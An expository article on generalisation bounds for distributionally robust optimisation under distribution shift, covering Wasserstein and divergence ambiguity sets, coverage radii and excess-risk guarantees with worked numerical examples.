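# Generalisation bounds for distributionally robust optimisation under distribution shift

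## Background: learning from one distribution and being tested on another

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses a statistical model, or any other decision under uncertainty, by its worst expected loss over a set of probability distributions rather than its average loss on one data set. Statisticians, engineers and operations researchers use it when future data may not resemble the data they have. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how badly a model trained on a sample can do on new data. Classical bounds assume that the new data follow the same distribution as the sample. Bounds for DRO are meant to weaken that assumption, and how far they succeed depends a good deal on which quantity they bound.

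### Loss, risk and choosing from data

A learner receives $n$ examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each usually an input $x$ with a label $y$, drawn independently from a source distribution $P$. From a fixed collection of predictors it must pick one. A loss function scores the predictions: squared error for a number, say, or 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. It saves notation to fold predictor and loss together, as Lee and Raginsky (2017) do in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*. So $f(z)$ is the loss that one candidate predictor incurs on example $z$, and $F$ is the class of all such functions. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss,

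$$R(P,f)=\mathbb{E}_{P}[f(Z)].$$

The learner does not know $P$ and cannot compute this. What it can compute is the average loss on the sample, $R(P_n,f)=\frac1n\sum_i f(z_i)$, where the empirical distribution $P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the function $\hat f$ in $F$ with the lowest such average. Its excess risk is the price of not knowing $P$:

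$$R(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R(P,f).$$

A model with zero excess risk can still be poor, since every function in $F$ may be poor. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, distinguish estimation error, which is the excess risk within the class, from approximation error, which is the gap in risk between the best function in the class and the best function of any kind. The bounds for DRO concern only estimation error.

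If a function is fixed before the data arrive, its average loss on the sample approaches its risk by the law of large numbers, with a typical gap of order $1/\sqrt n$. ERM, however, uses the sample to choose the function. Suppose $F$ consists of 1,000 classifiers that guess labels by independent coin tosses, and the sample has ten examples. Each classifier has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so the probability that at least one does is about 62%. In that case, ERM picks a classifier that makes no errors on the sample but has a true error rate of one half.

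The bias always runs in this direction. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it under the name "optimizer's curse": averaged over samples,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f\in F}R(P_n,f)\Big]\le \min_{f\in F}R(P,f),$$

because the minimum inside the expectation can adapt to the accidents of each sample. The training loss of the chosen function is therefore on average too low, even though the training loss of any fixed function is right on average.

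A three-way split, which Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) use in *Deep learning*, shows where the difficulty sits. Let $f^*$ be the function in $F$ with the lowest risk. Then

$$R(P,\hat f)-R(P,f^*)=\big(R(P,\hat f)-R(P_n,\hat f)\big)+\big(R(P_n,\hat f)-R(P_n,f^*)\big)+\big(R(P_n,f^*)-R(P,f^*)\big).$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat f$ minimises the training loss. The last bracket converges to zero by the law of large numbers because $f^*$ is fixed. That argument does not cover the remaining bracket, $R(P,\hat f)-R(P_n,\hat f)$, because $\hat f$ depends on the training data. The standard remedy is to bound the gap for all functions in $F$ at once, by controlling $\sup_{f\in F}|R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)|$, which also bounds the gap for $\hat f$. This is called uniform convergence, and the bound gets looser as $F$ grows.

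### How the target can differ from the source

The model is now tested on a target distribution $Q$ that differs from $P$. A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) compares the usual types of shift, each of which holds one factor fixed while another changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, suppose a hospital trains a model to predict heart disease from age, mostly on patients under fifty, and then uses it in a clinic for retired people. The clinic's patients are older, but the chance of disease at any given age is the same in both places.

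Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes the label proportions $p(y)$ but keeps $p(x\mid y)$ fixed. Suppose a model is trained in July to recognise influenza from symptoms and is then used in January. People with influenza are as likely to have a cough or fever as they were in July, but many more people have influenza. Someone with a fever is therefore more likely to have influenza in January, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes too, whereas covariate shift keeps it fixed by definition.

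Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of a new threshold for what counts as positive. If doctors lower the limit for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, the label of a patient at 135 changes from healthy to ill, although the patient's blood pressure is the same. Unlabelled data from the target cannot reveal this shift, because the distribution of inputs has not changed.

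Real distribution shifts are seldom purely of one type. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with the change in human height and weight over the last century, while the proportion of men and women stayed the same. If the task is to predict sex from height, this is not purely covariate shift, because a person 170 centimetres tall is more likely to be a woman in the taller population than before. The relation between input and label has therefore changed too.

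Concept shift is also not always well defined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the source distribution does not determine $p(y\mid x)$ at inputs where it has no mass. If no source patient is over seventy, the source relation is undefined at age eighty. A measure that averages the difference between the source and target relations over the target's patients can then take arbitrary values.

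In its basic form, DRO does not use this taxonomy. It considers only how far $Q$ is from $P$ as a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so it can cover any type of shift that is small under the chosen distance.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

DRO replaces the average over the sample with a maximum over an ambiguity set $\mathcal A(P_n)$, a set of distributions around the empirical one:

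$$\min_{f\in F}\ \max_{Q'\in\mathcal A(P_n)}R(Q',f).$$

The set is usually a ball, made up of every distribution within a radius $\rho$ of the centre. The robust risk is the worst risk in that ball,

$$R_\rho(P,f)=\sup_{Q':\,D(Q',P)\le\rho}R(Q',f),$$

for some measure of distance $D$, and DRO minimises $R_\rho(P_n,f)$. At $\rho=0$ the ball holds only $P_n$ and the method is ERM. For the Wasserstein balls defined below there is an opposite extreme, noted in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018): once the radius reaches the diameter of the data space, the ball contains every distribution concentrated on a single point. DRO then guards against the single worst data point imaginable, and the sample has no influence at all.

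The worst-case idea is much older than its use in machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed guarding against the worst value of an uncertain parameter without using probabilities, and in 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the maximin rule a foundation in decision theory. Balls around a reference distribution, typically the empirical one, came into use in the 2010s. The word "robust" has a separate history in statistics, where it refers to outliers and errors in the training data. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two fields by whether the data are corrupted before the model is fitted,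 as in robust statistics, or the distribution changes afterwards, as in DRO.

### Distance as the cost of moving mass

The most important distance for what follows is the Wasserstein distance. Picture $P$ as a pile of earth and $Q$ as the shape the pile should take. A coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of two points $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ has distribution $Q$. It amounts to a transport plan, since it fixes how much mass goes from each place to each other place. With $\Pi(P,Q)$ the set of all couplings,

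$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\|Z-Z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ this is the least total of mass times distance. Take two distributions on a line. $P$ puts weight 0.5 on the point 0 and 0.5 on the point 1. $Q$ puts 0.25 on 0, 0.5 on 1 and 0.25 on 3. Here is one coupling, with a row for each point of $P$ and a column for each point of $Q$:

| | to 0 | to 1 | to 3 | total (P) |
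|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| from 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| total (Q) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Only 0.25 of the probability mass moves, from 0 to 3, so the average distance moved is $0.25\times3=0.75$. Drawing $Z$ and $Z'$ independently is also a coupling, but its average distance is 1. No coupling can have an average distance below 0.75, because the mean of $P$ is 0.5, the mean of $Q$ is 1.25, and the mean cannot rise by more than the average distance moved. Hence $W_1(P,Q)=0.75$.

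A second plan, which moves 0.25 from 0 to 1 and another 0.25 from 1 to 3, does equally well when $p=1$. When $p=2$, distances are squared, which penalises long moves. The two short moves then total $0.25\times1+0.25\times4=1.25$, while the single long move totals $0.25\times9=2.25$. The smaller total gives $W_2(P,Q)=\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$.

$W_1$ suits learning theory because it limits how far risk can change. Suppose $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between data points. Then for any coupling the two risks differ by at most $\mathbb{E}_\pi|f(Z)-f(Z')|\le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|Z-Z'\|$, and the cheapest coupling gives

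$$|R(P,f)-R(Q,f)|\le L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

In the example $f(z)=2z$ has $L=2$ and risks of 1 and 2.5. The difference is 1.5, exactly $2\times0.75$.

With labelled data, we must choose how much a difference in labels adds to the distance between two data points. In a classification example, Lee and Raginsky add 1 to the distance between inputs whenever the labels differ. Other models make the distance infinite when the labels differ, so every distribution in the ball has the same label proportions as the sample, which rules out label shift.

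### What reweighting cannot do

An $f$-divergence compares distributions by the factor $dQ/dP$ by which $Q$ raises or lowers the weight that $P$ gives to each point:

$$D_\varphi(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\varphi\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP}(Z)\Big)\Big],\qquad \varphi\ \text{convex},\ \varphi(1)=0.$$

(The "$f$" in the name refers to this $\varphi$, not to the loss.) Taking $\varphi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\varphi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence. In the example above, both are infinite because $Q$ has mass 0.25 at 3, where $P$ has none. The same is true for every $\varphi$ that grows faster than linearly. Total variation, with $\varphi(s)=\frac12|s-1|$, stays finite. It equals 0.25 here, and would still equal 0.25 if that mass were at 300 instead of 3.

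A Kullback–Leibler or chi-square ball around $P_n$ contains only distributions on the $n$ training points. These distributions can make a rare group of examples common, which is often the shift a user fears, but they cannot include examples absent from the training set.

Lee and Raginsky give a small example in which this matters. Let $P$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, inside a data space $[0,2]$, and let $F$ contain two functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$. The function $f_0$ has loss 1 everywhere, while $f_1$ has loss 0 below 1 and a large loss, here 100, from 1 upwards. All training points lie below 1, so ERM returns $f_1$. DRO with a Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius also returns $f_1$, because reweighting points with zero loss leaves the average loss at zero. A Wasserstein ball allows mass to move to points where $f_1$ has loss 100. Moving the top fraction $m$ of $P$ to the point 1 gives a distribution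 at Wasserstein distance $m^2/2$ from $P$, so a ball of radius $\rho \le 1/2$ allows $m$ to be as large as $\sqrt{2\rho}$.

| | risk on P | risk on Q, uniform on [0.1, 1.1] | robust risk, W₁ ball around P, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $f_1$ | 0 | 10 | about 45 |

DRO still has to work from a sample, and with a very small radius it can make the wrong choice. At $\rho=0.0001$ the robust risk of $f_1$ around $P$ is about 1.4, so $f_0$ remains the right choice. With 100 training examples, however, DRO selects $f_0$ only if some example falls within 0.01 of the edge, which happens about 63% of the time.

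### Three guarantees that share a name

Papers on DRO use "generalisation" for at least three different statements about the trained model $\hat f$.

A certificate is a number computed from the sample that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is no smaller than the model's risk:

$$R(P,\hat f)\le R_\rho(P_n,\hat f).$$

If the target $Q$ lies in the ball around $P_n$, the worst-case risk of $\hat f$ over that ball is, by definition, an upper bound on $R(Q,\hat f)$. Such a bound, called a certificate, does not show whether another function would have done better, and it may be loose. For example, if no loss exceeds $M$, then $M$ is a valid but useless certificate.

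Excess robust risk compares worst cases with worst cases:

$$R_\rho(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f).$$

When it is small, DRO on the sample does nearly as well as DRO with full knowledge of $P$ would have done.

Excess risk on a given target compares $\hat f$ with the best function for the distribution that the model actually meets:

$$R(Q,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R(Q,f).$$

Setting $Q=P$ gives back the ordinary excess risk of the case without shift.

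These quantities can take completely different values. Suppose DRO with $\rho=0.1$ returns $f_0$ in the example above. The certificate is 1, which holds for every target. The excess robust risk is 0, and so is the excess risk on the shifted target, uniform on $[0.1,1.1]$. But if there is no shift ($Q=P$), the excess risk is 1, so $f_0$ is the worst model in its class on that target even though it minimises the robust risk.

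Blanchet and colleagues distinguish two purposes of the ball. Its radius should shrink to zero as the sample grows if the ball protects against overfitting, but stays fixed if the ball protects against shift. They add that the choice of fixed radius depends on how much variation the user wants to guard against, so it is not purely a statistical problem. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most theory has bounded either performance on the source or the worst case over the ball. Experiments, however, usually measure performance on a particular target. A guarantee for a particular target needs some information about the shift, because reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is in general impossible.

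## The coverage guarantee and how large the ball must be

The simplest guarantee for DRO is a certificate for the source distribution, and its proof takes one line. If the ball of radius $\rho$ around $P_n$ contains $P$, the worst risk over the ball is at least the risk on $P$:

$$R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)\quad\text{for every } f.$$

The inequality holds for all functions at once, so it holds for $\hat f$ even though DRO chose $\hat f$ after seeing the data. If the ball contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the minimised worst-case loss $R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$ is a certificate with at least that probability. The argument does not use the size of $F$ or need uniform convergence over it. The remaining step is to find a radius that makes coverage, the event that the ball contains $P$, likely enough.

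### A radius that contains the source

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, took that radius from a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin on how fast an empirical distribution approaches its source. The theorem requires light tails: for some exponent $a>1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp(\|Z\|^a)\big]<\infty.$$

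Bounded data always satisfy this, and normally distributed data satisfy it with any $a$ between 1 and 2. The exponential distribution just fails, and distributions with power-law tails fail badly. Under the condition, for $\rho\le1$ and $d\neq2$,

$$\Pr\big[W_1(P,P_n)\ge\rho\big]\le c_1\exp\big(-c_2\,n\,\rho^{\max(2,d)}\big),$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $a$, on the value of the expectation above and on the dimension $d$. (The case $d=2$ has a slightly more complicated formula.) Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\rho$ gives

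$$\rho_n(\delta)=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(2,d)}$$

once $n\ge\log(c_1/\delta)/c_2$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's finite-sample guarantee is the one-line argument with this radius: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the optimal value of the DRO problem is at least as large as the risk of its solution on $P$.

The drawback is that the radius shrinks slowly when $d$ is large. Halving a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for $d=10$. The table omits the constants and shows only $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$.

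| dimension d | data needed to halve the radius | value at n = 1,000 | value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 times | 0.71 | 0.50 |

For images of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784 and the factor is about $10^{236}$.

A sharper proof could not remove this exponent. Let $P$ be uniform on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, and draw a ball of radius $r$ around each of the $n$ training points. Together the balls cover a volume of at most $n\,v_d\,r^d$, where $v_d$ is the volume of the unit ball. If $r$ is chosen so that this volume bound is one half, at least half of the mass of $P$ lies farther than $r$ from every training point. Any transport plan from $P$ to $P_n$ must move that mass by at least $r$, so $W_1(P,P_n)\ge r/2$. In ten dimensions, this lower bound is 0.21 with 1,000 points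 and still 0.11 with a million, wherever the points fall.

A large radius makes the certificate loose. For a loss with Lipschitz constant $L$, the certificate can exceed the average training loss by as much as $L\rho$. For losses that grow faster than linearly, the gap can be infinite, as in an example from Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0 on the real line, and let the loss be $z^2$, so that the sample is $n$ copies of 0 and the true risk is 0. Moving a fraction $\rho/s$ of the mass to the point $s$ gives a distribution at $W_1$ distance exactly $\rho$ from the original. This distribution is in the ball, and its risk is $(\rho/s)\,s^2=\rho s$. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, the certificate is infinite for every positive radius. Jumps in the loss cause a similar problem. If the loss is instead 0 at $z=0$ and 1 for $z>0$, the certificate equals 1 for every positive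 radius. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn rule out both cases by assumption, and then prove that the certificate converges to the lowest achievable risk as $n$ grows, provided that $\delta$ shrinks at a suitable rate such as $\exp(-\sqrt n)$.

They do not recommend the formula for practical use. The constants from Fournier and Guillin's proof are so conservative that the probability of the ball missing $P$ is far below $\delta$. The formula also depends on the data only through the sample size. And the certificate may be valid even when the ball misses $P$. They advise choosing $\rho$ by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. However, both methods use source data, so neither can be used to determine how far a target will be from the source.

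### From a certificate to excess risk

From coverage, Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also derive a bound on excess risk. With $f^*$ again the function in $F$ that has the lowest risk on $P$,

$$\begin{aligned}R(P,\hat f)-R(P,f^*)={}&\big(R(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)\big)+\big(R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,f^*)\big)\\&+\big(R_\rho(P_n,f^*)-R(P,f^*)\big).\end{aligned}$$

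Coverage makes $R(P,\hat f)-R_\rho(P_n,\hat f)$ at most zero. The difference between the robust risks of $\hat f$ and $f^*$ is at most zero because $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$R(P,\hat f)-R(P,f^*)\le R_\rho(P_n,f^*)-R(P,f^*).$$

This split needs no bound over all of $F$, unlike the corresponding one for ERM, because the only function remaining on the right-hand side is $f^*$, which is fixed.

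For a $W_1$ ball the remaining step is the triangle inequality. Every distribution in the ball is within $\rho$ of $P_n$, and $P_n$ is within $\rho$ of $P$, so every distribution in the ball is within $2\rho$ of $P$. If $L_*$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f^*$, the excess risk is at most

$$2L_*\,\rho_n(\delta)=2L_*\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(2,d)}.$$

Adding functions to $F$, however many there are and however wildly they oscillate, doesn't change this bound unless one of them has a lower expected loss than $f^*$ under $P$. That function then becomes the new $f^*$, and its Lipschitz constant enters the bound. Zeng and Lam therefore describe the bound's dependence on $F$ as minimal.

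Uniform convergence has not disappeared, though. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein,

$$W_1(P,P_n)=\sup_{g\ \text{with Lipschitz constant}\ \le 1}\big(R(P,g)-R(P_n,g)\big),$$

so coverage is itself a statement of uniform convergence, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. This replaces the class that the user chose with a fixed class, which is a good exchange if $F$ is huge and irregular and a poor one if $F$ is small. With only two bounded functions in $F$, ERM has excess risk of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, while the coverage bound is still of order $n^{-1/d}$.

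### A distance for which coverage is cheap

The slow rate belongs to the Wasserstein distance, not to the three-term argument. Zeng and Lam also apply the argument to the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares distributions through a kernel. A kernel $k(z,z')$ measures the similarity of two data points; the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/\sigma^2)$ is the usual example. Each kernel defines a space $H$ of functions with a norm $\|h\|_H$ that is small for smooth functions, and the MMD between two distributions is the largest difference in mean over functions with norm at most 1. This class is much smaller than the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions. If $k(z,z)\le K^2$ everywhere, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the MMD between $P$ and $P_n$ is at most

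$$\rho=\frac{K}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big),$$

and DRO with this radius has excess risk at most $2\rho\,\|f^*\|_H$. The dimension does not appear. With a Gaussian kernel ($K=1$), $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 examples, the radius is 0.034 and the bound is $0.069\,\|f^*\|_H$.

Requiring $f^*$ to belong to $H$ is a strong condition. If the data space has an interior, the space of a Gaussian kernel contains no nonzero polynomial, so it excludes an ordinary squared-error loss. For smooth losses outside the space, Zeng and Lam approximate $f^*$ by functions inside it. The norm of the approximation grows as the fit improves, and balancing the norm against the approximation error gives a bound that shrinks only as an inverse power of $\log n$.

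Balls that reweight the training points have a more basic coverage problem. If $P$ has a density, a Kullback–Leibler ball around $P_n$ contains $P$ with probability zero. When $P$ has only $m$ possible values, Zeng and Lam prove a bound of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ for a chi-square ball if $n\ge10^6m^2/(p_{\min}^3\delta^2)$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest value. For ten equally likely values and $\delta=0.05$, this condition requires at least 40 trillion examples.

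Their experiment with the MMD ball produces a striking number. The loss of a parameter vector $\theta$ on a data point $z$ is

$$\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+z^\top(\theta-v),$$

where $v$ is a fixed vector and $z$ is uniform on $[-B,B]^5$. Since $z$ has mean zero, the risk of $\theta$ is $\frac12\|\theta-v\|^2$ and the best choice is $\theta=v$. Zeng and Lam averaged 500 runs for each setting. With $n=200$ and $B=100$, DRO had excess risk below $10^{-20}$, and ERM had about 10.

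This problem suits DRO unusually well because the loss at $\theta=v$ is zero for every $z$, so $\|f^*\|_H=0$ and the bound on excess risk is zero. The robust risk of $v$ is also zero at any radius. Every other $\theta$ has positive risk on $P$, so its robust risk is positive once the ball contains $P$. DRO then returns $v$ exactly, and making the ball larger does no harm. Without constraints on $\theta$, ERM fits the noise and returns $v-\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the sample mean, with excess risk $\frac12\|\bar z\|^2$.

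The learner also knows $v$ in advance, so it could have returned the right answer without any data. Zeng and Lam picked the best radius from a grid between 0.01 and 1. They present the experiment as a check of the theory, not as advice on choosing a radius, and it works as a check. With $B=1$ and $n=50$, the excess risk falls steeply as the radius grows, then stays near $10^{-19}$ for radii from 0.5 to 1. The formula gives a radius of 0.49 at $\delta=0.05$. A bound that grows with the radius could not explain this flat stretch. But in an ordinary problem, where even the best model's loss varies between data points, a larger ball does distort the choice of model, and the experiment does not measure by how much.

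### A target outside the source

The three-term argument never uses the fact that the training data came from $P$. It only needs the distribution on which we measure risk to lie in the ball. Zeng and Lam therefore replace $P$ with a target $Q$ throughout, and $f^*$ with $f_Q^*$, the function that is best on $Q$. By the triangle inequality,

$$W_1(Q,P_n)\le W_1(Q,P)+W_1(P,P_n),$$

so a ball around the sample contains $Q$ if its radius is the size of the shift plus the sampling error:

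$$\rho=W_1(P,Q)+\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\delta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(2,d)}.$$

With this radius, and with light tails for $P$, the trained model satisfies

$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le 2L_Q^*\,\rho$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L_Q^*$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f_Q^*$. The same holds for MMD with the MMD versions of both terms. As $n$ grows, only the sampling part disappears. A term $2L_Q^*W_1(P,Q)$ remains however much source data the learner collects.

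The earlier example with the constant loss $f_0$ and the loss $f_1$, which jumps from 0 to 100 at the edge of the source data, shows when this bound is strong and when it is uninformative. For the target that is uniform on $[0.1,1.1]$, the shift is 0.1 and the best function is $f_0$. A constant loss has Lipschitz constant zero, so the bound guarantees zero excess risk. DRO achieves this, while ERM has excess risk 9. If there is no shift, the best function is $f_1$, which has no finite Lipschitz constant because of the jump, so the theorem guarantees nothing. DRO with a radius of 0.1 does have positive excess risk in this case, because it still returns $f_0$, which is worse than $f_1$ on $P$.

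Zeng and Lam argue from these bounds that DRO may have a larger advantage over ERM under shift than without it. The standard analysis of ERM multiplies $W_1(P,Q)$ by the largest Lipschitz constant in $F$, because ERM might return any function in the class. The DRO bound contains only the Lipschitz constant of $f_Q^*$. This compares two upper bounds, and ERM can do much better than its bound, for example when it returns a smooth function. By their argument, DRO should help most when $F$ contains many steep functions and a smooth one that does well on the target.

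The user must know $W_1(P,Q)$, or an upper bound on it, to set this radius, and labelled source data alone provide neither. Some domain-adaptation methods estimate the shift from unlabelled target data, under an extra assumption about labels.

### Smaller radii, with the source outside the ball

Coverage is sufficient for a certificate but usually not necessary. The inequality $R(P,f)\le R_\rho(P_n,f)$ holds whenever the ball contains some distribution on which $f$ does at least as badly as on $P$, and this distribution may differ for each $f$.

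For linear losses $f(z)=\theta^\top z$, the ball can be much smaller than one that contains $P$. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $P$ and $\bar z$ the sample mean. Shifting every training point by $\mu-\bar z$ gives a sample with mean $\mu$, so every linear loss has the same risk on it as on $P$. The shifted sample is at distance $\|\mu-\bar z\|$ from $P_n$, so a ball with that radius gives a valid certificate for all linear losses. For a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, this radius is about $\sqrt{10/1000}=0.1$, which is far too small for the ball to contain $P$. Halving it takes four times the data, whereas halving the radius needed to contain $P$ takes about 1,024 times the data.

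How small the radius can be depends on $F$. If $F$ contains every function with Lipschitz constant 1, a certificate for all of $F$ implies $R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)\le\rho$ for every $f\in F$. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, this means $W_1(P,P_n)\le\rho$, which is the coverage condition again. A radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ in high dimension is therefore possible only for smaller classes, and all the results below restrict $F$.

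For linear regression and classification, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove both kinds of bound. Their naive one uses coverage, with a rate that counts the label as an extra dimension. Their improved one restricts the weight vectors and reaches a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. The restriction includes a lower limit on the size of the weights, which seems odd at first, since small weights usually make a model safer. The reason is that the protection from the ball is proportional to the weights. When only inputs can move, many losses, including the hinge and logistic losses, satisfy

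$$R_\rho(P_n,f_\theta)=R(P_n,f_\theta)+\rho L\|\theta\|,$$

where $L$ is here the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction. If the true risk can exceed this by a small error $\epsilon$, and $\|\theta\|$ is at least $c$, then $\epsilon\le(\epsilon/c)\|\theta\|$, so a slightly larger radius absorbs the error. With weights near zero it cannot.

Jose Blanchet and several coauthors chose the radius based on the optimal parameter instead of the risk. According to Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, they looked for the smallest ball likely to contain at least one distribution with the same optimal parameter as $P$. When estimating a mean by least squares, for example, the optimal parameter for any distribution is its mean, and the shifted sample from the linear example has the right mean and lies at distance $\|\mu-\bar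 z\|$ from the original sample. The radius is again of order $n^{-1/2}$, and it yields a confidence region for the parameter. But the result is asymptotic, with the dimension fixed as $n$ grows, so it gives no certificate for a particular sample size.

Gao's own theorem holds for finite samples and for losses that need not be linear. Instead of light tails in the earlier sense, it assumes a transportation-information inequality, which for $W_1$ states that some constant $\tau$ satisfies

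$$W_1(Q',P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,P)}\quad\text{for every } Q',$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}_P[\exp(a\|Z\|^2)]<\infty$ for some $a>0$. Bounded data satisfy it with $\tau$ equal to twice the squared diameter of the data space.

The inequality leads to a small radius as follows. Suppose the training loss of a fixed function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ falls short of its risk by $\varepsilon$ or more. Large-deviation theory limits the probability of this to $e^{-nD}$, where $D$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ of any distribution on which $f$ has mean $R(P,f)-\varepsilon$ or less. Any such distribution is at $W_1$ distance at least $\varepsilon/L$ from $P$, so the assumption gives $D\ge\varepsilon^2/(\tau L^2)$. Hence, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

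$$R(P,f)\le R(P_n,f)+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau t}{n}}.$$

If the data space is unbounded and $f$ reaches its steepest slope far from the data, the right-hand side equals the robust risk with radius $\sqrt{\tau t/n}$. For data in a region of diameter 1, with 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this radius is 0.077 regardless of dimension.

A data-dependent choice of $f$ brings back the need to treat the whole class. Gao covers the parameter space with a finite grid at precision $1/n$ and applies the bound to every point of the grid. For a model with $k$ parameters, this raises the radius to order $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to logarithms, and adds an error term of order $1/n$ for the gaps in the grid:

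$$R(P,f)\le R_{\rho}(P_n,f)+\epsilon_n\quad\text{for all } f\in F.$$

A finer argument removes the dependence on $k$ for linear predictors. The assumption about the steepest slope can fail in simple problems. In one of Gao's examples, a shop pays a holding cost $h$ per item if it orders too much and a cost $b$ if it orders too little. The loss has a different slope on each side, and the worst case over the ball may not reflect the steeper one. Multiplying the radius by the ratio of the larger cost to the smaller makes the certificate valid again. Gao also derives an excess-risk bound of order $n^{-1/2}$ on $P$, up to logarithms. In all of these results the radius shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the theorem does not cover a target at a fixed distance from the source.

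### Exact certificates that also allow for shift

Two later results remove the error term and let the radius stay fixed. In 2023 Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, proved one for $W_2$ balls and smooth losses. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extended the approach to general transport costs and to losses with kinks, such as those of neural networks with ReLU units. Both work with a dual formula for the robust risk, which for $W_1$ is

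$$R_\rho(P_n,f)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda(Z)]\Big\},\qquad \phi_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z')-\lambda\|z-z'\|\big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance for moving a data point. When $\lambda$ is large, the penalty outweighs the increase in loss from moving the point, so $\phi_\lambda(z)$ is close to $f(z)$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, every point moves to where $f$ is largest.

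The formula contains the sample only through an average of $\phi_\lambda$, and such averages have sampling errors of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. Suppose that the best $\lambda$ is never below some $\lambda_{\text{low}}>0$, and that for all such $\lambda$ and all $f$ the sampling error divided by $\lambda$ is at most $\alpha/\sqrt n$. Then

$$\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_\lambda]\ \ge\ \lambda\Big(\rho-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\Big)+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda],$$

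and taking the infimum over $\lambda$ on both sides gives

$$R_\rho(P_n,f)\ge R_{\rho-\alpha/\sqrt n}(P,f)\quad\text{for all } f\in F.$$

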